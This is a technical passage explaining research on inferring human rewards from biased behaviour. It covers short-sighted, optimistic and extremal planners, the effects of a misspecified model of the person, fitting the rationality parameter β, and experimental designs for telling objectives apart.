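The behaviour of the driver with the longest horizon revealed almost nothing about its weight, because all four weights led to much the same merge. With 3 or 5 steps, a driver who cared enough about speed overtook the car in front by leaving the road. The reductions in log loss fit this explanation. Splitting four equally likely candidates into two pairs lowers the loss by ln 2 = 0.693, and separating one from the other three lowers it by 0.562. So it seems that the 3-step behaviour split the weights into two pairs, and the 5-step behaviour separated one weight from the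 other three.

The last two rows are weaker evidence. They cover only one true reward, and Chan and colleagues started the search for the best-fitting reward from the true weights to rule out search failures. The best score also came from the driver who planned 5 steps ahead, although the inferred weights were closest to the truth for the driver who planned 3 steps ahead.

### Why a biased person can reveal more

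A person's behaviour is informative if it would have been different with different rewards. Mutual information measures this:

I(r; π) = H(r) − H(r | π)

Here r is the reward function and π is the person's policy. H(r) is the entropy of the prior, which equals the average log loss of an observer who sees nothing. H(r | π) is the average log loss of an observer who knows the policy and has a matching model. The mutual information, H(r) − H(r | π), is therefore the largest average improvement in log loss over the prior that any inference method can achieve.

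Whether a bias raises or lowers it depends on the problem. Take the choice between b and three 1s again, this time with planners who make no mistakes:

| Possible values of b | Expected-sum planner | Max-reward planner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or 2 | always takes the three 1s; information 0 | takes b only if it is 2; information 0.69 |
| 2 or 4 | takes b only if it is 4; information 0.69 | always takes b; information 0 |

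With the original three values and β = 2, one choice by an expected-sum planner gives more information on average (0.38) than one choice by the max-reward person (0.28).

If b comes first, an extremal person's choice reveals the same 0.28 for every α. If b comes after two steps with zero reward, its value falls to α²b, while the value of three 1s is still 1. One choice then reveals 0.26 at α = 0.9, 0.05 at α = 0.5 and nothing at α = 0, because a person who looks only at the first step never considers b. An extremal person can therefore reveal a lot about early rewards but little about late ones.

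The choices of a person who tracks their running maximum can also reveal how much they enjoyed something in the past. In the earlier example with two bets, the wide bet pays 12 or 0 and the narrow one 9 or 7. Suppose the observer thinks the person's first reward was equally likely to be 0 or 6. A max-reward person values the wide and narrow bets at 6 and 8 after a 0, and at 9 and 8 after a 6. At β = 1, they take the wide bet with probability 0.12 after a 0 and 0.73 after a 6, so seeing them take it raises the observer's probability of a 6 from 50% to 86%. An expected-sum planner would choose the same way after either reward, so their choice would reveal nothing about it.

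### Two propositions

Chan and colleagues prove in their first proposition that, for any number of states, there are problems in which a rational planner's policy carries no information about the rewards, while the policy of some biased planner that never acts at random identifies them completely.

A problem with two states and two actions is enough. In both states, pressing the left button pays r, which is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and pressing the right button pays nothing. A rational person always presses left, so the observer cannot tell the four values apart. But there are four ways to assign a button to each state, and a person could use them as a code:

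| r | In state 1 | In state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | left |
| 2 | left | right |
| 3 | right | left |
| 4 | right | right |

An observer who knows the code can determine r, but the code also means that a person with r = 4 never earns anything. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of irrationality is contrived.

The second proposition uses a more familiar model of the person, Boltzmann rationality. In some problems with one state and two actions, a rational planner's behaviour again reveals nothing about the reward, but a Boltzmann-rational person's behaviour identifies it completely. Suppose one action gives a reward of r and the other gives none. A rational person always takes the rewarded action. At β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational person takes it with probability 0.73 if r is 1, 0.88 if r is 2 and 0.95 if r is 3. Each reward leads to a different rate of mistakes, so the rate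 determines the reward.

This result assumes that the observer knows the exact probabilities, which in practice requires watching many choices. With these three candidates, a single choice lowers the average log loss by only 0.03, from 1.10 to 1.06. If r is 2, the observer needs about 73 choices on average before the evidence favours 2 over 3 by twenty to one. The observer must also know β beforehand, because doubling β and halving r leaves the rate of mistakes unchanged.

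The difference matters when a helper has to act in a new environment. Suppose it must decide whether to take a gamble that pays r with probability 2/7 and otherwise loses 1. The average payoff is (2r − 5)/7, which is positive if r is 3 and negative if r is 2. The helper could work out whether to take the gamble from the Boltzmann-rational person's mistakes, but not by copying the rational person. Chan and colleagues prove a general version of this example.

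Lawrence Chan, the lead researcher, had published a related result in 2019 showing that, when people are still discovering what they like, someone who acts informatively can be a better partner for a robot than someone who always picks what looks best. In *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper* (2026), Chan writes that the 2019 paper called this surprising, but that it was "pretty obvious". The propositions about planning may be obvious too, since a person who tries to earn the most reward has no reason to show what they want. Less obviously, common biases also made behaviour more informative in the simulations, though nobody designed them to.

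### How the optimist gives away the larger prize

The slippery grid has squares next to a hole where a rational person makes the same move whichever prize is larger. Imagine a square with a hole worth −10 to the left, a prize of 4 above, a prize of 1 below and safe ice to the right. From the ice, a detour leads to the larger prize, which makes it worth 3. Each move succeeds with probability 0.8 and slips to either side with probability 0.1. The moves are worth:

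| Move | True expected value | Value to an optimist with ω = 3.16 |
|---|---|---|
| up, towards the 4 | 2.5 | **3.99** |
| right, away from the hole | **2.9** | 3.75 |
| down, towards the 1 | 0.1 | 2.97 |

A rational person steps right, because moving up or down risks a slip into the hole. They would still step right if the prizes swapped places, so an observer can't tell from the step where the larger prize is. The optimist almost ignores the hole and heads straight for the larger prize, moving up in one case and down in the other, so an observer with a matching model can tell the two cases apart from a single step.

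The rational person may still reveal the answer later, when the detour reaches one of the prizes, so the optimist's advantage is likely to be greatest on short paths. The advantage also depends on the risk being large enough to make the rational person take a detour. Without the hole, the rational person would go straight for the larger prize too.

Other biases let an observer distinguish other rewards that lead a rational person to act the same way. A person who plans only five steps ahead goes to a nearby prize if it is worth 1 and ignores it if it is worth 0, while a rational person takes the long way round to a prize worth 4 in both cases. A Boltzmann-rational person makes fewer mistakes when both prizes are worth 4 than when both are worth 1, so the observer can infer how high the stakes are, whereas a rational person follows the same policy in both cases.

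Learning can have a similar effect. In an example by Giles and Chan, a person has two buttons that each deliver an apple or a banana. If both buttons give each fruit half the time, someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so their choices don't show which fruit they like. Someone who doesn't know the odds will react to the fruit they get. Suppose a fruit they like is worth 1, one they dislike is worth −1, and β is 2. After an apple from the left button, a person who likes apples presses left again with probability 0.88, and a person who dislikes them does so with probability 0.12.

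On a grid like the one above, Giles and Chan found that learners could reveal more about their rewards than fully informed people at β = 2, but less at β = 10. When people make few random errors, as at β = 10, their settled behaviour already shows their rewards clearly, and the early trial and error only delays that behaviour.

### Limits of the experiments

All the people in these experiments are simulated, and each has a single bias of constant strength. Real people may be optimistic about some things and not others, and the evidence in the previous section gives little support to the idea that people plan by considering only the best possible outcomes.

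The comparison also favours the biased planners. Chan and colleagues tried many settings for each bias and counted the bias as helpful if any of them beat the rational planner, which had only one setting. Picking the best of several noisy results overstates how well that setting performs. The similar results on the grid make pure luck less likely, but Chan and colleagues also picked the best settings there after seeing the results. In practice, an observer cannot choose how biased a person is. The setting ω = 3.16 does not describe a typical optimist either, because its effect depends on the units of reward.

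The assumption that the observer knows the person's bias is even stronger. Chan and colleagues say that benefiting from a bias requires a precise model of it, and their own tests with wrong models gave much worse results. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an observer cannot tell from behaviour alone which part of it is bias. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later* (2026), Lawrence Chan describes how psychologists get around this by creating situations in which they can assume that they know either the bias or the preference. For example, they may suppose that students in an experiment want to earn as many dollars as possible.

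The observer also assumes that the true reward is on the list of candidates. It always is in the simulations, but Chan writes that the rewards considered in practice almost certainly do not include a person's true preferences. A prior that treats all rewards alike can also favour some behaviour over others. Lazzati and Metelli show that if every reward between −1 and 1 is equally likely, some policies are more likely to be optimal than others before the observer has seen anything. Similarly, in the choice between b and three 1s, if b is equally likely to be 0.5, 2 or 4, a max-reward planner who makes no mistakes takes b in two cases out of three, and an expected-sum planner who makes no mistakes takes it in one.

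Based on this finding, Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. This might work in a simulator, but it could be dangerous on a real road, because the most informative driver in their experiment sometimes went off it.

### Later tests

Ghosal and colleagues tested matching models on a larger grid of 10 by 10 coloured squares, with 1,000 candidate rewards and five demonstrations per person. They measured regret, the share of the possible improvement over random behaviour that a helper loses by following the inferred reward. For simulated people who were both short-sighted and extremal, with γ and α at 0.5, the matching model had an average regret of 0.05, compared with 0.37 for a Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1. Fitting β to the person lowered the Boltzmann-rational model's regret to 0.11. The standard errors were around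 0.1, so the experiment does not show whether the matching model is better than the fitted Boltzmann-rational one.

They also point out that a bias can affect one kind of feedback and not another. An optimist misjudges the odds when planning a route, but the odds don't matter when the optimist compares two finished routes. An observer who suspects optimism can therefore ask for comparisons. This would not help with a peak-seeker, who presumably judges finished routes by their peaks too. For short-sighted people, comparisons can even be harder to use than demonstrations. When Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who discounted the later parts of the routes they compared, the matching model recovered the rewards well over a narrower range of γ than from demonstrations.

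The most informative type of feedback also depends on how much random error people make. When people were highly rational, demonstrations carried the most information, because a demonstration is a choice among all possible routes. A well-chosen comparison carried more when people made many errors, because an erratic person with every route available will often do something uninformative, while a comparison can limit them to two options that distinguish the candidate rewards.

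Few tests have involved real people, and none of those used the extremal or optimistic updates. Ghosal and colleagues told seven people the rewards and asked them to demonstrate and compare routes. Fitting β to each person gave better results from demonstrations than assuming β = 1, but the study did not model any particular bias. Hong and colleagues derived a bias from recorded human demonstrations and found that more accurate models of the person led to more accurate inferred rewards with real people too.

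Several groups have tried to avoid specifying the bias by hand. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate people's planning, but it brought only a small gain. The network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, which cancelled much of the benefit of capturing the bias. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) skips the model of planning and learns to predict rewards directly from behaviour. This can handle any kind of bias in principle, but it needs data from people whose rewards are already known. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) estimates the biases themselves by inferring from people's actions what they paid attention to.

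*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) requires less than a full model of the person. It combines several imperfect demonstrators, each with a stated limit on how far they fall short of the best behaviour, and looks for rewards compatible with all of them. In the single-choice example, the person gives up 1 point of total reward by taking b = 2 over three 1s. If the observer allows for a loss of up to 1 point, the values 2 and 4 remain possible and 0.5 does not. If the observer allows for no loss, only 4 remains, and the true value of 2 is wrongly ruled out. A higher limit is less likely to rule out the true value, but it leaves more candidates.

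Developers of large AI systems have mostly used a simpler method. Lawrence Chan notes that by 2022 the standard approach was to train a reward model on human preferences, without representing people's uncertainty about what they want. He thinks the more elaborate formal models were too hard to apply to large systems, and that researchers have largely abandoned them for good reason. He still thinks it is important to model how people fall short of the ideal, and writes that his 2019 paper would have been much stronger with a simple application to real human data.

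## What a wrong model of the person does to the inference, and how to detect it

A biased person's behaviour can be very informative to an observer who knows the bias. Chan and colleagues also tested an observer who treats everyone as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, whatever their real bias. In the random MDPs and the driving simulator, this observer did far worse than one with a matching model, and could even do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. Using the wrong model mattered much more than which bias the person had.

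In one of their grids, a person who plans at most four steps ahead walks to a nearby prize because the larger prize is beyond that range. The observer assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational. Such a person would take that path only if the nearby prize were worth nearly as much as the distant one, so the observer wrongly concludes that it is.

The high β probably makes the inference worse. An observer who assumes β = 0 learns nothing and keeps the prior, so the best choice of β never does worse than the prior on average. Suppose the max-reward person from the previous section, whose b is 2, takes b over three 1s in nine choices out of ten. An observer who assumes an expected-sum planner has a log loss of 16 at β = 2 and 1.32 at β = 0.1, compared with 1.10 for the prior. At the lower β, the observer is less confident but still considers b = 4 the most likely.

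A roughly correct model is often much better than the Boltzmann default. In many of Chan and colleagues' simulations, an observer who knew the type of bias but assumed the wrong strength did better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did an observer who confused planning only a few steps ahead with discounting the future heavily, which are both kinds of short-sightedness.

For example, suppose a reward of b = 2 comes after two steps with no reward, and an extremal person with α = 0.9 and β = 2 chooses it over three 1s. The log loss is 0.95 for an observer who knows α, 1.15 for one who assumes α = 0.7, and 2.13 for one who assumes an expected-sum planner. Assuming the wrong α makes the inference slightly worse than having no evidence, and assuming the wrong type of planner makes it much worse.

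### Fitting β to a biased person

A developer who doesn't know the bias can still estimate how erratic the person seems. Ghosal and colleagues gave simulated people four practice reward functions and collected five responses for each. Because they knew the practice rewards, they could find the β that made these responses most likely. They then compared inference with this fitted β, with a default of β = 1, and with the true model of the bias.

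Fitting β reduced regret for extremal and short-sighted people, though using the true model often reduced it much further. Fitting β did not help for optimists or pessimists. For them, regret rose as ω moved away from zero, under both the default and the fitted β.

One reason is that no single β describes an optimist. If all rewards double, an extremal or short-sighted person's values double too, so the same β still fits. But an optimist's beliefs change with the stakes, so the β that fits changes as well. In the table, an optimist with ω = 0.1 chooses between a sure amount and a 0.1 chance of twice as much. They are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 given their own distorted odds. The last column gives the β that an observer who uses the true odds would need to fit their choices.

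| Sure amount | Prize | True advantage of the sure amount | Advantage to the optimist | β that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 5 | 2 | 1.73 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 2.68 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 20 | 8 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| 15 | 30 | 12 | −5.72 | none |

At the highest stakes the optimist usually gambles. No positive β can explain this, because β changes how strongly a person favours the better option, not which option is better. Ghosal and colleagues found that the best-fitting β varied more between reward functions for optimists than for short-sighted people. This scaling is not the whole explanation, since they gave all their reward functions the same overall size. A β fitted to practice tasks may therefore be wrong for the real task.

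Another reason is that the behaviour may not distinguish the true reward from other candidates. Ghosal and colleagues measured how closely a Boltzmann-rational person with each candidate reward would match the biased person's choices. All candidates matched about equally badly for optimists and pessimists with ω at 40 or −40, and about equally well for a very short-sighted person with γ = 0.1. The choices therefore did not favour the true reward in either case. Likewise, for extremal people, fitting β worked about as well as using the true model at values of α where some candidates matched much better than others, and worse where all matched about equally. The fitted β hardly varied for extremal people, even where the inference did poorly, so neither a stable β nor a close fit shows that the inferred reward is right.

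### Why a low guess for β is safer

Suppose a person with β = 0.5 values A one point above B, and so chooses A 62% of the time. The observer starts out thinking that A and B are equally likely to be the better option by one point. After one choice, the observer's average log loss is 0.66 if they assume the true β. If the assumed β is ten times too low, the average loss is 0.69, about the same as before the choice. If it is ten times too high, the average loss is 1.89, because the observer becomes 99% sure after one choice and is wrong 38% of the time.

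This matters if the helper can wait instead of acting on a guess. If acting gains 1 point when the guess is right and loses 3 when it is wrong, the helper should act only when it is more than 75% confident. The overconfident helper acts at once and loses 0.51 points on average, while the other two wait for more evidence.

Ghosal and colleagues prove that a suboptimal choice makes the true reward look exponentially less likely as the assumed β grows. If the person never makes mistakes, the true reward remains one of the best-fitting rewards at any β, so assuming too low a β mainly slows learning. In their simulations with Boltzmann-rational people, overestimating β raised regret considerably. Underestimating it hardly affected regret but increased the error in the inferred reward values. A low guess is therefore safer for a helper that only has to choose good actions than for someone who wants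 to know how much each thing is worth.

In their study with seven people, the benefit of a fitted β seems to have depended on how hard the feedback was to give. Demonstrations were hard because participants had to steer at six steps per second, and the marker kept sliding if they pressed nothing. Participants answered comparisons almost perfectly. The researchers fitted β for each of five reward functions using the other four, and the improvement was significant for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but not for comparisons (p = 0.34).

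The gain was clearest when the algorithm also chose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). An observer that overestimates how well people steer may keep asking for demonstrations when comparisons would be more useful. The 35 trials came from seven people, so they were not fully independent.

### How far a small error can move the estimate

These experiments use large biases, while the theoretical disagreement described in the first section is about small ones. In an example by Hong and colleagues, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and an unknown parameter θ determines whether low or high numbers give more reward. The person follows the Boltzmann model, except that when θ is below 0.001 they are strongly drawn to a tiny interval around one high number. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann model and sees that number infers a high θ, although a θ near zero explains it much better.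 The interval can be so narrow that the Boltzmann model is almost perfect on average.

The conditions of their more optimistic result rule out such sudden jumps. In full, its limit on the error is

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

where the KL divergence compares the person's choice probabilities with the model's, averaged over the states the person visits. The constant c is larger when the log-probabilities of choices curve more sharply as the rewards change.

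Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that a wrong discount factor can cause, but this bound can be very loose. If Sam plans with γ = 0.7 and the observer assumes 0.8, the bound is 67. With the Boltzmann model and ordinary Q-values at β = 1, the actual divergence is about 0.02 in either state.

The result also does not cover max-reward people in general. It requires c to be above zero, which means every change in the rewards must affect the choice probabilities. If a path already contains a reward of 9, raising another reward on it from 2 to 5 does not affect a max-reward person's choices. Even a perfect model of this person could not recover the smaller reward from such choices.

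Hong and colleagues found in two kinds of test that better models of the person give better reward estimates. They varied short-sightedness and false beliefs about the odds on three small grids, then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, where the observer had to infer the landing pad's location. Players often underestimated gravity and crashed before reaching the pad. They trained a network to imitate the players and gradually moved the observer's model from near-perfect play towards this imitation. The most accurate model therefore came from the players' own recordings, and a developer rarely has such a close imitation of a person whose goal is unknown.

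Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic partly because they measure error differently. Their distance between two reward functions is 0 if both rank all policies the same way, and 1 if the rankings are opposite. They prove that when choice probabilities change continuously with the rewards, a tiny error in the observed policy can lead to a distance of almost 1.

Skalse and Abate's measure of error can disagree sharply with Hong and colleagues' when two options are nearly equal. If A is worth 5.01 and B is worth 5, a person with β = 1 chooses A 50.25% of the time. If the values are swapped, they choose A 49.75% of the time. A small error in these percentages therefore reverses the inferred ranking, which is the largest possible error on Skalse and Abate's scale. The squared error that Hong and colleagues use would be only 0.0002. A helper who picks the wrong option once loses only 0.01 points,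 so the squared error is the better guide here. The ranking matters more if the helper will make the same choice thousands of times.

Skalse and Abate also prove that an arbitrarily small error in γ or in the transition probabilities can cause a large error in the reward. The result for γ follows from the family of reward changes, described in the first section, that leave behaviour the same. Suppose the observer assumes γ = 0.81, and h is 1,000 for one state and 0 for all others. The change adds 810 points for entering that state and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it one step later. At γ = 0.81 these amounts cancel, so the observer cannot tell whether the reward includes them. At γ = 0.8 the later loss counts for only 800, so entering the state gains 10 points, and a larger h would increase the gain.

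Few people have rewards like these. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the candidate rewards may avoid some of their negative results. For example, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that a wrong γ does no harm if only one transition has a reward, since γ then does not affect which policies are best. A developer can therefore reduce the risk by using a short list of plausible rewards, provided the true one is on it.

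The same paper gives a more practical condition under which an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality, with unlimited data and no restriction on the rewards, correctly infers which policies are best. The condition is that the person's most likely action in every state is the best one and that every action has some chance of being chosen. Sam meets this condition at mild levels of optimism, because Sam still rests when sick as long as ω is below about 0.38. An expected-sum planner who misjudges the total and usually picks spike over steady does not meet it. The guarantee covers only the environment in which the observer watched the person, so a helper can still go wrong elsewhere.

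### Relying less on a fixed model

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* uses limits on each person's losses, so the observer needs no model of how people err. Adding another person can only narrow the set of possible rewards. Because different people rule out different wrong rewards, combining their limits can, under certain conditions, identify rewards that make the best policy optimal even if nobody comes close to that policy. The paper also constructs cases in which the limits work almost perfectly while two standard methods, one assuming noisy planning and the other ranking demonstrators, keep a large error.

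Those guarantees hold only if the stated limits are correct, and the observer gets no warning when a limit is too tight. A constant reward makes every policy equally good, so it is never ruled out, and the observer never ends up with an empty set of possible rewards that would reveal the mistake.

Changing the environment can also reduce ambiguity. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the observer choose the transition probabilities under which an expert demonstrates a task. The observer first tries each available environment, then picks the one that should reveal the most about the parts of the reward still uncertain. This method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with. They assume a noisily optimal expert with a known β. If that assumption is wrong, the guarantee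 includes an extra error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the best behaviour.

A more flexible approach is to learn how the person plans. Shah and colleagues simulated people on 14-by-14 grids, including perfect planners, short-sighted people, people who discount inconsistently over time, and people who are over- or underconfident about the odds. Half of the simulated people also made random errors. The table shows the share of the maximum reward that a helper earned by following the inferred reward, averaged over all the simulated people.

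| Model of the person | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| network trained to imitate perfect planners | 67.0% |
| network trained to imitate Boltzmann-rational planners | 79.7% |
| network trained on the person's behaviour in tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| network trained first on perfect planners, then on the person's behaviour | 86.4% |
| exact calculation for a near-perfect planner | 71.9% |

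Learning the planner clearly worked better than giving the same network a fixed assumption. But for a simulated person who planned perfectly, the exact calculation earned 98.1%, while the learned planners earned about 87%. This gap is the loss from inaccurate planning mentioned in the previous section. Learning compares better on average, because the exact calculation did poorly with some of the other simulated people.

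The learned planners used 8,000 demonstrations, and in the third row 7,000 of these came with known rewards. Without either known rewards or initial training on perfect planners, the helper's share fell to 2.6%. The method also assumes that a person plans the same way in similar tasks, and the simulations did not include anyone focused on peaks. For a developer with few demonstrations, a short list of explicit models is probably more practical.

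### Testing which objective a person follows

An observer with such a list can test it with choices where the models' predictions differ. In the tests below, the person knows how many points each option gives. The table shows the more likely choice under each objective, with α = 0.9 for the extremal person, ω = 0.3 for the optimist and ω = 0.6 for the entropic person. The narrow bet gives 9 or 7 points and the wide bet gives 12 or 0, with both outcomes of each bet equally likely.

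| Test | Expected-sum | Max-reward | Extremal | Optimist | Entropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 12 or 9, 9, 9 | 9, 9, 9 | 0, 0, 12 | 0, 0, 12 | 9, 9, 9 | 9, 9, 9 |
| three tosses for 8 or 0, or three sure payments of 4.5 | sure | tosses | tosses | tosses | tosses |
| one toss for 8 or 0, or one sure payment of 4.5 | sure | sure | sure | toss | toss |
| narrow or wide bet after a reward of 0 | narrow | narrow | narrow | wide | wide |
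| narrow or wide bet after a reward of 6 | narrow | wide | narrow | wide | wide |
| sure 5 or a 0.1 chance of 10 | sure | sure | sure | gamble | gamble |
| forecast for the 0.1 chance | 10% | 10% | 10% | 69% | 10% |

Every column is different, but separating all five objectives takes more than one row. People also make random errors, so the observer should repeat each test and compare how probable the full set of answers is under each model.

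#### Duration with the peak held fixed

The simplest version of the test offers a choice between rewards of 9, 0, 0 and 9, 9, 9. Only max-reward and extremal people are indifferent between the two. Optimism and a taste for risk don't affect the choice, because both outcomes are certain.

An inattentive person also looks indifferent, so the version in the table gives the short option a higher peak, which gives max-reward and extremal people a reason to choose it. The peak comes last because if it came first, as in 12, 0, 0, a short-sighted person would also choose that option.

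Repetition is another confound. If the person tires of the activity, so that the second and third 9 are each worth only 1 to them, the three add up to 11 and an expected-sum person will choose the 12. Using different activities with similar ratings would reduce this problem. Both options should take up the same time, so that the person does not choose the shorter one just to leave early. It is also better to ask before the person has tried either option, since the peak-end rule can affect choices based on memory.

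#### Spread with the average held fixed

In the earlier choice between three coin tosses for 8 or 0 and three sure payments of 4, an expected-sum person is indifferent, while the other four objectives favour the tosses. If the sure payments rise to 4.5, the expected-sum person prefers them to the tosses.

A single toss then separates people who care about peaks from those who like or overrate gambles. With only one payment, the highest reward equals the sum, so max-reward and extremal people take the sure 4.5. The optimist values the toss at 7.33 and the entropic person values it at 6.86, so both still choose the toss.

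These predictions assume that 8 points are worth twice as much as 4. Someone who needs 8 points for a concert ticket may gamble even if they maximise an expected sum, and someone who values each extra point less may refuse gambles even if they care about peaks. People may also enjoy the toss itself. If they expect a second try and can keep the better result, the single toss is worth 6 points on average and is a sensible choice, so the observer should tell them clearly that the first result is final.

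#### A reward granted first

Granting a reward before the choice tests whether the person keeps track of their best result so far. A max-reward person chooses the wide bet far more often after a reward of 6 than after a reward of 0. Under the other four objectives, including the extremal one, the earlier reward should not affect the choice, so finding no change does not rule out a focus on peaks.

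A windfall may also make people more willing to gamble, whatever their objective. A larger windfall helps rule this out. After a reward of 20, neither bet can improve a max-reward person's record, so they choose each half the time. If the extra money itself encourages gambling, a reward of 20 should increase the share of wide bets further.

Someone aiming for a particular total can also change their choice. For example, a person who has 6 points and needs 18 can get there only with the wide bet. The observer should ask about such targets and make clear that the first reward and the bet belong to the same episode, since a max-reward person may otherwise start again from zero.

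#### Openly stated odds

Suppose someone prefers a one-in-ten chance of winning 10 to a sure 5. They may believe their chance of winning is above one half, or the prize may be worth more than 50 to them. Many of the economic models that Rawat and Rust survey infer preferences by assuming that people maximise expected reward given their beliefs, so a mistaken assumption about those beliefs can distort the inferred preferences. The difference matters to a helper, who should correct a false belief but may need to respect a strong desire for the prize.

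Telling someone the odds should change their choice if they were merely misinformed. The entropic person and the optimist in Chan and colleagues' model both keep gambling, so the observer also needs a forecast to tell them apart.

People may repeat the official number without believing it, or suspect that the odds are false. Drawing from a visible bag with one red ball and nine white ones makes the odds easier to trust. The game should not depend on skill, because someone may have good reason to think they will do better than average. The person should also start with no reward. If they have already collected a 5, the gamble gives an expected highest reward of 5.5, so a max-reward person would take it even with correct beliefs.

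#### Calibration on known rewards

All these tests rely on knowing what the points are worth to the person. Practice tasks can provide this if the person accepts the stated points as their goal. A single β should then fit an expected-sum person who makes random errors across tasks of similar difficulty, while an optimist's best-fitting β should change with the stakes. β can also be stable for extremal people, so the observer also needs to compare how well each model predicts choices it was not fitted to.

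Practice can also help distinguish a preference for peaks from a planning error. If the payment depends on the total reward, someone who merely likes high peaks in daily life should be able to choose steady over spike. Someone who keeps choosing spike may have trouble planning for a sum, may have misunderstood the instructions, or may care more about the excitement than the payment. Paying for the highest single reward in another round tests whether they can follow both rules.

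Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to make people adopt a reward function, although calibration has worked in a driving simulator. Difficult controls, such as those in their study, can make a person seem less rational than they are. Shah and colleagues warn that people probably have different biases in different kinds of tasks, so the practice tasks should resemble the real one.

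The observer can then test the whole procedure by treating one of the practice rewards as unknown and inferring it from the person's choices. If the model repeatedly has a higher log loss than the prior, the developer should not use it to infer that person's real preferences.
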